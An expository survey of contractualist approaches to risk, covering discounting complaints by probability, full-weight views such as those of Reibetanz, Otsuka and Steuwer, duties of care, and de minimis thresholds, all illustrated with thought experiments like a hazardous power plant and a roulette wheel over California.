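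A potential victim can also become identifiable after a policy is under way. Fried discusses a pair of cases by Frances Kamm in which a town wants its ambulances to speed, which will save five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm permits this. But she would not let the town install a device that prevents a driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever braking would result in five patients' deaths. The device might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, but a pedestrian already in the road no longer has anything to gain from it.

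Frick can agree, because he requires each step of a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone takes it. But this means he must sometimes reject a policy that was in everyone's interest at the start, which weakens the principle that made Vaccine 2 look so clearly right.

### When the small risks cost more lives

Frick's argument for rescuing Jones would work equally well if the mine had many more workers. By making the mine safer, the owners could expect to save 20 lives if there were 1,000 other miners and 20,000 if there were a million, but no single miner's claim would be as strong as Jones's. Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism goes too far at some point, and proposes to limit it with a separate principle that takes account of the much greater loss of life.

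Rüger thinks this concedes too much. If contractualists may bring in total well-being whenever their theory gives a bad answer, ex post contractualists may too. They could choose Vaccine 2 by arguing that a million paralyzed legs are a greater loss than a thousand deaths. A theory that its supporters can adjust so freely is also hard to test. And the extra principle would not help with the hostages, because adding up the harms there also favors shooting at the weak box.

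In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), Joe Horton argues against the principle that, other things equal, we should minimize the strongest individual complaint. He argues that in certain cases involving risk, this principle has implausible results whether we base complaints on prospects or on outcomes. If he is right, ex ante contractualists cannot avoid the problem by becoming ex post contractualists, and the problem comes from considering only the strongest complaint.

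Public health officials face a version of this problem that epidemiologists associate with Geoffrey Rose. Suppose that, in the uneven plant case, one program would cut each close neighbor's risk from 50 micromorts to 30, saving about two lives a year. Another program, at the same cost, would remove the half-micromort risk of each of the 9.9 million other residents, saving about five lives a year. The largest complaint against the second program is 20 millionths, and the largest against the first is half a millionth, so proportional discounting with pairwise comparison favors the first program even though it saves fewer lives.

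Many people feel some pull both toward helping those most at risk and toward saving the greater number. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them. He concludes that the theory may not be a complete ethics of risk, but that it does identify considerations any such ethics needs.

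The ban on adding causes the trouble here. If we keep the discount and drop the ban, 20 expected deaths outweigh Jones's one, and five outweigh two. But dropping the ban entirely would bring back the problem of Transmitter Room. A middle course is to add up small risks of serious harm but not headaches. Francis (2024) takes such a course in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, starting from a form of limited aggregation. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a small number. That would allow the owners of a big enough mine to leave Jones and make the mine safer, without bringing in total well-being from outside the theory.

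### Fifty cents for an arm

Kumar's answer to people under flight paths relied on compensation, but Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims should get it. He uses Kumar's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when airplane debris hits him. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime.

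Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss. The airlines could pay that amount to each person they injure, or pay all ten million people $0.50 in advance and nothing later. Both schemes cost about $5 million, and both are worth $0.50 to each person beforehand. If the airlines raise the advance payment to $1, everyone's prospects are better under the advance scheme. So nobody has an ex ante complaint against it, and when debris takes Jeb's arm, the airlines can tell him they have already paid him $1. Endörfer calls this callous. The payments to the plant's close neighbors have the same defect, since the neighbor who dies receives no more than the others.

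One reply is that people would pay to avoid the fear of ending up like Jeb, and another is that most people dislike risk and would rather have insurance. Endörfer answers both by saying that if the chance is one in a million, a somewhat larger payment in advance should make up for the fear or the dislike of risk. Paying people both before and after wouldn't help either, because the airlines could again offer a little more in advance to anyone who gave up the later payment.

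A better reply is that Jeb has a claim to help after the accident, whatever the airlines paid him before. James makes this reply, saying that on the ex ante view, the question after an injury is what efforts people could reasonably expect from then on. By then Jeb's loss is certain, so his complaint is no longer discounted. The reply resembles Frick's requirement that we justify each step of a policy when we take it. Endörfer answers with a dilemma. If the help is only a trip to the hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it is worth $500,000, ex post contractualists can appeal to it too. They then have no reason to ban air travel, and discounting loses its main advantage over their view.

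The second half of this dilemma shows that the rival view is less strict than its critics supposed, but not that discounting is wrong. Its force also depends on compensation being possible. Endörfer accepts that nobody can compensate a person for her own death, and that if the debris killed people, ex post contractualists would generally have to prohibit air travel. So discounting keeps its advantage where the harm is death.

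The objection still identifies a weakness in discounting. The weakness arises within Jeb's own prospects, so it doesn't depend on adding across people. The remaining dispute is whether a fair offer beforehand settles what others owe him after the accident.

### Weights that are not proportional

So far each complaint has shrunk exactly as fast as the probability. A cautious person might think that too fast. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of individual choice, risk-weighted expected utility, in which a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. She does this with a function *r*, which turns the probability *q* of doing at least so well into the weight that she gives to that improvement. For someone who loses *L* with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing, applying the theory to complaints gives

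weight = *L* × (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)).

If *r*(*q*) = *q*, this is ordinary proportional discounting. If *r*(*q*) = *q*², the weight is *L* × (2*p* − *p*²), which for small risks is very nearly double the proportional weight. The formula can also reproduce the other two rules, so the three rules represent different attitudes to a small chance of losing everything. Setting *r*(*q*) to 0 for every *q* below 1 gives the full-weight rule. Setting it to 1 whenever *q* is above 1 − *t*, and to *q* otherwise, gives the threshold rule.

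Squaring the probability reverses one of the awkward verdicts. Each of the 26 hostages would now value the shot at the weak box at 9.25 and the shots at the other boxes at 9.50, so the rule saves the person in the weak box even when nobody can see inside. With 40 or more hostages, however, the awkward verdict returns. Ann would still choose Vaccine 2, which she would value at 9.98, against 8 for the alternative.

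Ordinary caution adds little to complaints about very small risks. Doubling a resident's complaint raises it from one millionth to two millionths, which is one fifty-thousandth of the worker's complaint about losing a leg. The risk at which planners would sacrifice the leg falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 20. For a one-micromort complaint to match the leg, a resident would have to treat a 99.9999 percent chance of survival like a 90 percent chance. Some people may feel that way about certain hazards, but such caution is extraordinary, and anyone who applied it consistently would find it hard to cross a road. Ordinary caution therefore does little to answer the objection that proportional discounting gives small risks too little weight.

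People also differ in how cautious they are. Scharding (2020), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that existing contractualist approaches, including the ex ante one, ignore these differences, so some people could reasonably reject the levels of risk they allow. She proposes an adjusted approach based on a population's average level of caution. This fits the contractualist practice of assigning complaints to a typical person, but it leaves her objection partly unanswered. If half the residents count a one-micromort risk as one millionth of a death and the other half count it as three millionths, the average is two millionths, and the cautious half can still object that the planners take their risk less seriously than they do.

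## Keeping complaints at full weight

Even a very cautious weighting leaves a complaint about a one-in-a-million risk tiny, yet the resident the plant eventually kills loses her whole life. Scanlon's original view started from people in her position. In a 1982 essay that Fried quotes, he imagined a principle that a self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anybody. Suppose some people, whom he called the Losers, fare extremely badly under this principle, and nobody would fare nearly as badly under an alternative. Scanlon thought the Losers could reasonably complain, even though the principle had been a good bet for everyone.

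Scanlon also worried about what could be justified as a good bet for everyone. Suikkanen describes a rule that would have officials pick a tiny minority at random and force them into painful and dangerous medical experiments. The chance of being picked could be so small, and the medical progress so valuable, that the rule improved everyone's prospects. Frick can block the rule by requiring officials to justify each step when they take it, but Scanlon preferred not to discount people's complaints by their chance of being harmed.

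In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon gave probability a different role. A harm's low probability does not weaken the victim's complaint, but it does affect how much care others must take to avoid causing the harm. He considered a principle that allows risky projects if people take a certain level of care. Someone who is seriously injured anyway has an obvious reason to reject this principle. The people who benefit can answer that they have done enough to protect others, and that a stricter rule would put an "unacceptable constraint on their lives". On this view, the resident who dies has a complaint with the full weight of a death, but the plant's operators may not have wronged her.

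Some readers think Scanlon was already judging by prospects in 1998, because he assigned complaints to typical people with "generic" reasons. Fried finds some support for this reading in the text but sides with the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who thinks it would mean that Scanlon had, without saying so, given up judging principles by their actual effects on particular individuals.

Scanlon later changed his mind, though less completely than people sometimes suggest. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) answered an objection by Alex Voorhoeve to his account of when people must bear the results of their own choices. He argued that the difficulty came from how contractualism handled risk, and that we should *sometimes* take a risk of harm into account ex ante. Rüger reports that Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article on social risk for the change. "Sometimes" allows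 for cases in which a complaint keeps its full weight, and other philosophers have tried to identify them.

### A mine somewhere in the field

Sophia Reibetanz gave an influential argument for full weight in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). In her example, a war has just ended, and a field near your village contains one unexploded mine. A hundred laborers are about to till the field, and one of them is certain to hit the mine and be seriously injured. Only you can operate the device that would remove it, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The laborer's injury would be ten times as bad as your pneumonia.

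If the pneumonia counts as 1 and the injury as 10, your complaint against going out is 1. Each laborer has a 1 in 100 chance of being the victim, so under proportional discounting each has a complaint of 0.1 against your staying in bed, and you may stay. If there were only nine laborers, each would have a complaint of about 1.1 and you would have to go, even though one person gets hurt in both cases if you stay in bed.

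Reibetanz thinks you must go out, however many laborers there are, because you already know that somebody will be injured and how badly. You don't know who it will be, but that is morally irrelevant, since you would owe the same to any of them, so it gives you no reason to discount the complaint by 99 percent. Frick objects that we don't reason this way about one person's gamble, where she has no complaint about losing if the odds were good enough.

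The argument depends on the certainty that someone will be hurt. Reibetanz stipulates this in the example. In the independent version of the plant, the chance of at least one death is 99.995 percent, but near certainty may not be enough for the argument.

### Dust, Wheel and Guns

Michael Otsuka devised a sequence of cases that removes this certainty in stages. In Steuwer's presentation, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the American Midwest, and the government can save millions of people in either of two ways. One releases a hazard over Florida that will cost a man named Bob Johnson his leg. The other endangers 40 million Californians, and the cases differ in how it does so:

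- In Dust, a dust cloud over California will kill exactly one person, who has a genetic predisposition that makes the dust lethal. Nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel in the sky will release a ball that kills exactly one Californian. The wheel is truly random, so nothing about the world beforehand settles where the ball will land.
- In Guns, which we met earlier, a separate random device aims at each Californian.

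Each Californian faces the same 1 in 40 million risk in all three cases. If a death counts as 1 and a leg as 0.1, as in the plant example, Bob's complaint is four million times as strong as any Californian's discounted complaint. Otsuka nevertheless thinks Bob should lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel, because somebody will die otherwise.

Guns is harder because perhaps nobody will die. There is a 63 percent chance of at least one death, a 26 percent chance of at least two, and an 8 percent chance of at least three. A complaint therefore can't be given full weight on the grounds that someone is certain to die.

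One response is to give the victim's complaint full weight when it is certain that someone will be harmed, and to judge by each person's prospects otherwise. Steuwer attributes a view of this kind to Reibetanz, and objects that the difference between the two sorts of case can be trivial. Suppose a coin toss will harm one person if it lands heads and another if it lands tails. Someone will be harmed unless the coin lands on its edge, which happens very rarely. It would be odd if that possibility changed what we may do to the two people. Likewise, a one-in-a-billion chance that the roulette wheel jams should not make it acceptable to spin it.

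The alternative is to let the complaint shrink gradually. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, argues that we should discount it by the chance that *someone* suffers the harm, not by the chance that a particular person does. Steuwer applies this by ranking everyone from worst off to best off in each possible outcome. "The worst-off Californian" will be a different person in different outcomes, but we can still calculate the chance that whoever fills that position dies. In Guns, that chance is 63 percent, so the worst-off person's complaint is 0.63. The second worst-off has a complaint of 0.26 and the third 0.08.

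The complaints of everyone on the list, down to the forty-millionth person, add up to exactly 1, the same total as in Wheel. Steuwer thinks ex post contractualists should treat the two cases alike, because each is expected to cost one life. Victor Tadros disagrees. In a simpler pair of options, one is certain to kill exactly one person. The other has a 75 percent chance of killing somebody, including a 25 percent chance of killing two, so the expected number of deaths is again one. Tadros prefers the second option because it may kill nobody. Steuwer answers that this makes a second death count for less than a first, though the second person to die loses just as much.

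Steuwer seems right about the second death, but a contractualist who compares complaints one against one can't easily follow his advice. She compares Bob's complaint with 0.63, not with the total. Bob still loses his leg, since 0.1 is less than 0.63. But if his loss counted as 0.8, she would protect California in Wheel and Bob in Guns, even though the expected loss of life is the same. The gap is widest in the correlated version of the plant, where the complaint shrinks to one millionth. Similarly, *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) finds that, for a given number of lives at stake, people usually take more care when the number of deaths is fairly predictable.

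### The county and the state

Discounting by the chance that someone dies has another awkward result, because that chance depends on how many people a decision covers. In a case that Steuwer calls Water, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical can neutralize it, but gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Suppose losing a little finger counts as 0.02 and dying counts as 1. If the state government decides, the chance of at least one death is 63 percent. The complaint against the chemical is then 0.63, which outweighs 0.02 and rules the chemical out.

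Suppose instead that each county decides for its own water. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, so the chance that anyone there dies is just over 1 percent. The strongest complaint against the chemical is then about 0.011, which is weaker than a complaint about losing a finger. The county may therefore use the chemical, and so may every other county of that size or smaller. (Steuwer divides larger places like Los Angeles further.) The counties wrong nobody, even though every Californian drinks the same water with the same risk as under the state's decision, which would have wronged somebody.

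Asking the counties to consider their choices together seems sensible, but the rule provides no way to decide which choices belong together. The same 40 million people could be part of a national policy or a worldwide one. Proportional discounting avoids this problem because each person's chance is the same whoever makes the decision.

### Doomed or merely unlucky

Steuwer proposes to discount complaints only by objective chance, which doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Complaints then keep their full weight in Dust but not in Wheel. In Dust, the same person has the predisposition whatever happens, and her chance of death is 100 percent. It looks like 1 in 40 million only because of our ignorance. In Wheel, before the spin, every Californian really does have a 1 in 40 million chance of dying.

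The table shows the strongest complaint against endangering California under each approach. Bob's complaint is 0.1.

| Case | Discount by degree of belief (Frick) | Discount by the chance that someone dies (Otsuka) | Discount by objective chance (Steuwer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 0.63 | 1 in 40 million |

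To defend the line he draws, Steuwer imagines the president explaining her choice to the victim. She could address Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara by name, or as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". Either way, she is speaking to one particular person, and the name makes no moral difference. But in Wheel, "the Californian who is going to die" does not yet refer to any particular person. Bob could fairly ask for whose sake he must lose his leg. If the government spares California, that question will never have an answer, because the wheel will never spin.

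He also argues from what people may do for themselves. No Californian facing the wheel would be allowed to take Bob's leg to avoid a 1 in 40 million risk. We would expect her to call an ambulance for Bob even if that exposed her to a similar risk. If she could not put her own safety first in these cases, she can hardly complain that the government did not do so for her.

The distinction also fits a story Anatol Rapoport told, without vouching for its truth, about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Only one pilot in four survived his missions. The base could have raised the odds to one in two by drawing lots, sending half the pilots on one-way flights with extra bombs in place of return fuel, and letting the rest stay home. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was right because the plan would doom the chosen pilots, whereas under the existing system each had some real chance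 of coming back. He would object even if the pilots took off without knowing which planes lacked fuel to return.

How the plant kills people now matters a great deal. If the fumes kill residents with a rare intolerance, each of those residents has a complaint of 1, and the worker must lose a leg to save them. If the plant instead kills through random accidents, with the same one-micromort risk to everyone, the strongest complaint is one millionth, and the worker does not have to lose the leg. Steuwer accepts the same distinction for vaccines, depending on whether their side effects come from a genetic predisposition or a random mutation. The victims' relatives might not see why this difference should matter.

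Planners may not know whether anyone is doomed, either. Dust stipulates that exactly one Californian has the predisposition. If scientists thought there was only a 10 percent chance that anyone had it, the government would have to weigh a certain death against a 90 percent chance that there is nobody to protect, which would again mean discounting by degree of belief.

Determinism poses a deeper problem. If the laws of physics settle where the ball will land, the victim in Wheel was doomed too. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe events. A person can choose to flip a coin but can't choose to flip it with a force of exactly 0.18346 newtons, and when we describe events in terms of what people can choose, coin tosses and road accidents are matters of chance. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level and thinks a moral theory shouldn't depend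 on them. Even if Steuwer is right about coins, it's hard to see why an undetectable gene should be treated differently, since the government in Dust can't choose to spare the person who has it, just as someone flipping a coin can't choose the exact force.

His view also allows a large loss of life. If the wheel released ten balls and killed ten people, each Californian's chance of death would still be only 1 in 4 million, and Bob would keep his leg. Steuwer defends this by arguing that three judgments most people share are inconsistent. They would accept ten expected deaths from a vaccine that spares all 40 million Californians a two-month limp. They would let Bob lose his leg to save ten people from the wheel. And they would let everyone limp for two months rather than take Bob's leg. Together, these judgments imply that the limps are worse than the ten deaths, the ten deaths are worse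 than the loss of Bob's leg, and the loss of his leg is worse than the limps. Steuwer rejects the second judgment. He concedes that there may be some number of deaths at which we should depart from contractualism altogether, much as many people think rights give way to prevent a catastrophe, but he doesn't say what that number is.

### Driving and flying

In *The Demandingness of Scanlon's Contractualism* (2003), Ashford objected that a contractualist who judges by outcomes would have to forbid air travel and other ordinary activities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry she co-wrote gives the example of a man who benefits from cars all his life until a driver who is not at fault kills him while he is walking his dog. He would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive. His complaint against allowing driving is that he died early, and nobody seems to have as serious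 a complaint against a ban.

But a ban would cause deaths too. Ambulances could not reach patients, and hospitals and shops would struggle to get supplies. Someone who dies because no ambulance could reach them has as grave a complaint as the man with the dog, so pairwise comparison gives a tie and no longer supports a ban. We then need a way to count the deaths on each side, which is the same problem we met with the lifeguard and the six swimmers.

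The reply also covers only some driving. We could allow ambulances and food trucks but forbid trips to the beach, and probably no one would die from missing those trips. Scanlon's appeal to unacceptable constraints works better against a ban on *every* activity that might kill someone. Such a ban would rule out most travel, building and medicine, and living under it might be bad enough to support a complaint comparable to that of someone who dies early. So the answer depends on whether we consider risky activities one at a time or all together, just as the answer in Water depended on who decided for whom.

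Steuwer can allow driving more directly. At the level he thinks relevant, it is not settled in advance who will die on the roads, so he discounts each person's complaint to reflect their small objective chance of dying.

### How much care is due

Scanlon's 1998 view needed no such discount, provided that drivers and airlines took enough care. *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* argues that a duty of care can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but that asking whether conduct harms others cannot. Much then depends on how demanding the duty is. Morgan-Knapp points out in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that the level of caution regulators adopt may determine whether a nuclear power plant is allowed.

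It's doubtful that anyone can set that level without using probability. The severity of the harm isn't enough to set it, because a death is equally bad whether its probability was one in ten or one in a million. A list of duties, such as inspecting valves and training staff, also depends on probability, even if planners can follow it without calculating anything. Whoever wrote the list included valve inspections and left out repainting the chimney because inspections make deaths less likely. Copying the precautions at other plants leaves open how those plants should choose theirs, and it would excuse carelessness across a whole industry.

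That leaves the demand to take every available precaution. Suppose the independent version of the plant exposes every resident to one micromort a year. As before, power is worth 3 and a death counts as 1,000,000. The operators can now install up to three of the filters. Each costs the same 1 a year per resident and removes four fifths of whatever risk remains.

| Filters | Each resident's risk (micromorts a year) | Expected deaths a year | Chance that anyone dies in a year | Each resident's prospect |
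|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 99.995 percent | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 86 percent | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 33 percent | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 8 percent | −0.008 |

If a victim's complaint always counts as 1,000,000, it will always outweigh the cost of the next filter. After the third filter, the power is no longer worth what it costs, so the town would do slightly better to close the plant. To stop adding filters before then, the operators need a reason for saying that they have done enough.

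In a 1947 negligence case, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the harm's probability multiplied by its size. The first filter imposes a burden of 1 on each resident and reduces her expected loss by 0.8, so under this rule the operators need not install it. But the rule is proportional discounting applied to precautions, and it leaves ten people dead each year.

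A stricter standard might require a precaution unless it costs more than ten times the expected loss it prevents. The operators would then install two filters but not the third, which would cost 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.032. This gives Scanlon's idea some content of its own, because people who impose risks on others would have to do much more than a person deciding about her own safety, who could weigh risks proportionally. But the number of filters required still depends on probability, and someone has to choose the multiplier.

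The stricter standard has another problem when the residents pay for the filters themselves. With two filters, every resident's prospect falls from 2 to 0.96, so everyone pays for more safety than she would choose. Frick would object to this for the same reason he objected to Vaccine 1. The standard is easier to defend if distant customers pay for the filters, because then no resident has to give up anything she values more than the added protection.

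## Treating chances below a threshold as nothing

With a threshold, the plant's operators could stop adding filters once every resident's risk fell below it, because a resident whose risk is that small has no complaint against them. Risk managers call such a risk *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the philosopher Martin Smith gives as "the law does not concern itself with trifles" in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. At our threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, or 10 micromorts, the operators would not need to install any filters.

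### Three ways to ignore a risk

The rule comes in at least three forms, which can disagree about the same plant.

Under the *improbable-outcome rule*, we evaluate each option separately. We drop every outcome whose probability is below *t*, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate the expected value as usual. The value of option A is then the sum of Pr(O | A and φ) × u(O) over all the outcomes, where φ means that none of the dropped outcomes happens and u(O) is the value of outcome O. Suppose the plant's only danger is the single explosion. Its chance of 1 in 1,000,000 is below *t*, so planners treat a year without an explosion as certain. Each resident's prospect is then 3, the value of the cheap power, instead of 3 − 1 = 2.

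The *small-change rule* compares two options by how much each person's chance of death differs between them. If nobody's chance differs by *t* or more, the options count as equally safe, and the choice depends on other grounds, such as cost. According to Adler, tests of individual risk usually work this way. Suppose better shielding would cut the risk to each of the 100,000 close neighbors from 50 micromorts a year to 45. The change is half of *t*, so this rule gives it no weight, although the shielding would save about one life every two years. The improbable-outcome rule counts the change, because a neighbor's risk is above the threshold with or without the shielding.

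Smith's own *abnormality rule* ranks outcomes by how much special explanation each would need, given the evidence. It ignores those above a set rank, however probable they are, and weighs the rest by their probabilities. For example, a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes but takes an hour needs a special explanation, such as a breakdown. It is unlucky when your poker opponent is dealt a better hand than your three of a kind, but it needs no such explanation.

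| What planners might ignore | Improbable-outcome rule | Small-change rule | Abnormality rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare intolerance, 1 micromort each | Ignore | Ignore | Count, if all we know is how common it is |
| One explosion, 1 micromort each | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore, if several safeguards would have to fail |
| Shielding that cuts 50 micromorts to 45 | Count | Ignore | Count, if deaths from the fumes are normal |

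### Why anyone would want a cut-off

One argument appeals to ordinary life. Smith imagines missing an ingredient while cooking and wondering whether to drive to the shops. He thinks about the time and whether the shops are open, but not about killing somebody on the way. At the 2025 American rate of one death per 91 million miles, a two-mile round trip has about a 1 in 45 million chance of causing a death.

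But most drivers also fasten their seat belts on such a trip, which would be pointless if the risk counted for nothing. Proportional discounting explains both habits, since the trip is worth the risk and fastening the belt takes almost no effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats seat belts as a way of reducing a person's overall risk. Wearing a belt could then be consistent with ignoring risks below a threshold, but only if drivers consider many trips together. People may therefore accept small risks without ignoring them.

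Another argument for a cut-off is that without one, tiny chances of enormous outcomes can outweigh everything else in a decision. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli found an early example in 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the version now standard, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays you $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each result adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the total is infinite, though you will probably win $4 or less. The naturalist Buffon was among those who objected that no bank could keep such a promise. Bernoulli proposed ignoring the very small probabilities. With *t* at 1 in 100,000, only the first 16 results count, and the game is worth about $16.

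Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this solution and would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He also aims to solve a puzzle called Pascal's Mugging. In Smith's version, a stranger demands your wallet and says he will otherwise order a nuclear strike that will kill billions. If you give his claim even a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, keeping the wallet means several expected deaths. Giving it a lower chance doesn't help for long, because the stranger can always threaten something worse.

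The puzzle is serious for anyone who adds up harms to different people, but much less so for a contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability and compares them one against one. Each person the stranger threatens has a complaint of one billionth of a death, or a thousandth of a micromort. Howard's man would accept a whole micromort for a few dollars, so a thousandth of one is worth less than a cent. On this view, you may keep your wallet even though everyone's complaint counts.

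The same is true of a related argument about headaches. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. If every headache counts equally, expected utility theory can represent this only by making death infinitely bad, and then even a tiny chance of causing a death makes it wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache. A threshold would permit the drive. But pairwise comparison never adds up the headaches, so it doesn't need to make death infinitely bad.

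The stranger's threat also differs from a known chance, such as the 1 in 40 million risk from the roulette wheel over California. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes ignoring low objective chances from ignoring low degrees of belief. Someone could dismiss the stranger's threat because its one in a billion probability is little more than a guess, and still take the wheel's risk seriously.

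### Where to set the level

Anyone who proposes a fixed threshold can be asked why it should not be half or twice as high. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled definition in the assumptions behind expected utility theory, but concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

One common approach is to set the threshold at a level of risk that people already live with. The average American's risk of death is about 20 micromorts a day, so planners might ignore anything below 1 in 50,000. But the daily risk is far lower for a healthy 30-year-old than for someone of 85. If planners used local averages, the same plant could be acceptable in a retirement town but not beside a college. The threshold would also fall as life became safer. And people don't simply ignore the risks they live with, since they spend considerable money and effort reducing them.

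Smith, citing Monton, suggests that we can instead work backward from judgments about cases. If we can reasonably ignore the chance of causing a death on the drive to the pharmacy, *t* must be above 1 in 45 million. If planners must take account of a one-micromort risk that kills about ten residents a year, *t* can be no higher than 1 in 1,000,000, and our 1 in 100,000 was too high. Together these judgments give a range for *t*, and people with different judgments will get different ranges. Working backward also means that the threshold can't settle the cases used to choose it. If we set *t* low because the ten deaths matter, we can't then cite *t* to show that they matter.

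### When a death would need explaining

Smith's case for using abnormality starts with another way of getting the painkillers. Suppose you could have them if you entered an innocent person in a lottery in which she would be put to death if the one marked ticket were drawn. With 100 million tickets, her risk would be less than half the risk that your drive kills somebody, so a probability threshold that lets you ignore the drive's risk also lets you ignore the lottery's. Smith would drive, but he would not hold the lottery however many tickets it had.

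His explanation is that a death on the road would mean that something had gone wrong, such as brake failure, while the marked ticket could come up as easily as any other. He ranks fully normal outcomes 0 and increasingly abnormal ones 1, 2 and so on. "Either X or Y" has the rank of whichever is less abnormal. Some ticket must come up, so "one of these tickets comes up" has rank 0. The tickets are all alike, so each has rank 0 too, and nobody may ignore the marked one. The rule for "either X or Y" also stops planners from making a risk ignorable by dividing it into smaller ones.

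But forbidding Smith to ignore the lottery is not enough to make him reject it. The abnormality rule still weighs the marked ticket by its probability. If a death is only finitely bad, then with enough tickets the expected loss becomes smaller than even a small advantage of the lottery, such as cheaper painkillers. To reject the lottery however many tickets there are, Smith would have to treat the death as infinitely bad. The rule would then be close to the full-weight rule for normal risks, while still allowing people to ignore abnormal ones. The example may also be persuasive partly because it ends in a deliberate killing, which a plant's emissions do not involve.

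Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections to the rule, and Smith answers them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that the rule can treat two options as equal when one is never better and might be worse. Suppose two safety valves cost the same and work equally well, except that only one holds in conditions so abnormal that the rule lets planners ignore them. The rule then ranks the valves equally. Smith is willing to accept this, but he also suggests breaking ties by ordinary expected value. That works only for exact ties, so if the better valve costs a dollar more, the rule still lets planners buy the other one.

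Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that Smith's theory would let people ignore abnormal risks that are easy to deal with, such as treatable diseases. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A person with a rash or a tick bite can't dismiss Lyme disease, but he thinks someone with no symptoms and no known bite can reasonably ignore it when booking a trip. He adds that people are always free to consider such a risk, because his theory also permits them to choose by ordinary expected value.

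Their third objection is that high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, are the most dangerous, even though building materials rarely give them off. Smith answers that a high reading would call for explanation if these particular materials had tested clean, but not if we knew only the average level.

It is hard to tell whether the plant's rare intolerance is more like the radon or the Lyme disease. If all we know is that one person in a million has it, the radon answer suggests that planners must count it. But a resident with no sign of the intolerance resembles the traveler with no sign of Lyme disease. If her death would be abnormal, and the other residents are like her, then on Smith's ranking the death of *someone* in the town is equally abnormal, even though such a death is 99.995 percent likely.

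Smith concedes that his rule can ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he defends this with an example about two grocery shops. The road to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so a driver who takes it is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car and indirectly set off a nuclear war. Smith thinks the driver should choose by distance and prices. That seems right for a shopper, but preventing explosions is part of a plant designer's job. Suppose a plant has two safety valves and can explode only if both jam. If that is abnormal enough to ignore, then under Smith's rule adding a third valve has no value.

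This offers a stopping point that doesn't depend on probability, which Scanlon's account of due care lacked. The operators have done enough when a death would need a special explanation. But someone still has to decide how much explanation is enough, and the answer would be the same whether an explosion could kill ten people or ten million.

### Adler's case against thresholds

Adler first asks whether a threshold would make sense for ideal decision makers, who never reason badly and always try to do what morality requires. They may lack information, but thinking takes them no time or effort.

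A consequentialist of this kind maximizes expected welfare. If P is the chance of an explosion under some option, the option's expected welfare is

P × (expected welfare if there is an explosion) + (1 − P) × (expected welfare if there is not).

As P falls, the explosion matters steadily less, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. A rule that ignores the explosion when P is below some level may come close to the right answer, but that is no reason to use the rule if we can work out the right answer without effort or expense. Adler shows that the same argument holds if we care only about people's health.

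Rights look like a better basis for a threshold. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. If any chance of killing someone violated their rights, almost every action would be forbidden. Adler doubts that a threshold solves this problem. He thinks his driving has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing both a pedestrian and himself, so a threshold at that level might still forbid it. By the figures for 2025, his estimate is too high for a short trip, but the risk from a year of driving might reach one in a million.

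A threshold would also excuse too much. Adler imagines someone who, for thrills, exposes you to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills you, he has surely wronged you. One could apply the threshold only to unintended risks, but Adler has a second case, similar to our example of the rare intolerance. A chemical is harmless except to people with a very rare mutation, who die early. One form of it greatly improves their health while they live, and the other does them no good. Under a threshold, the polluter is excused in both cases, even though the benefits ought to make a difference.

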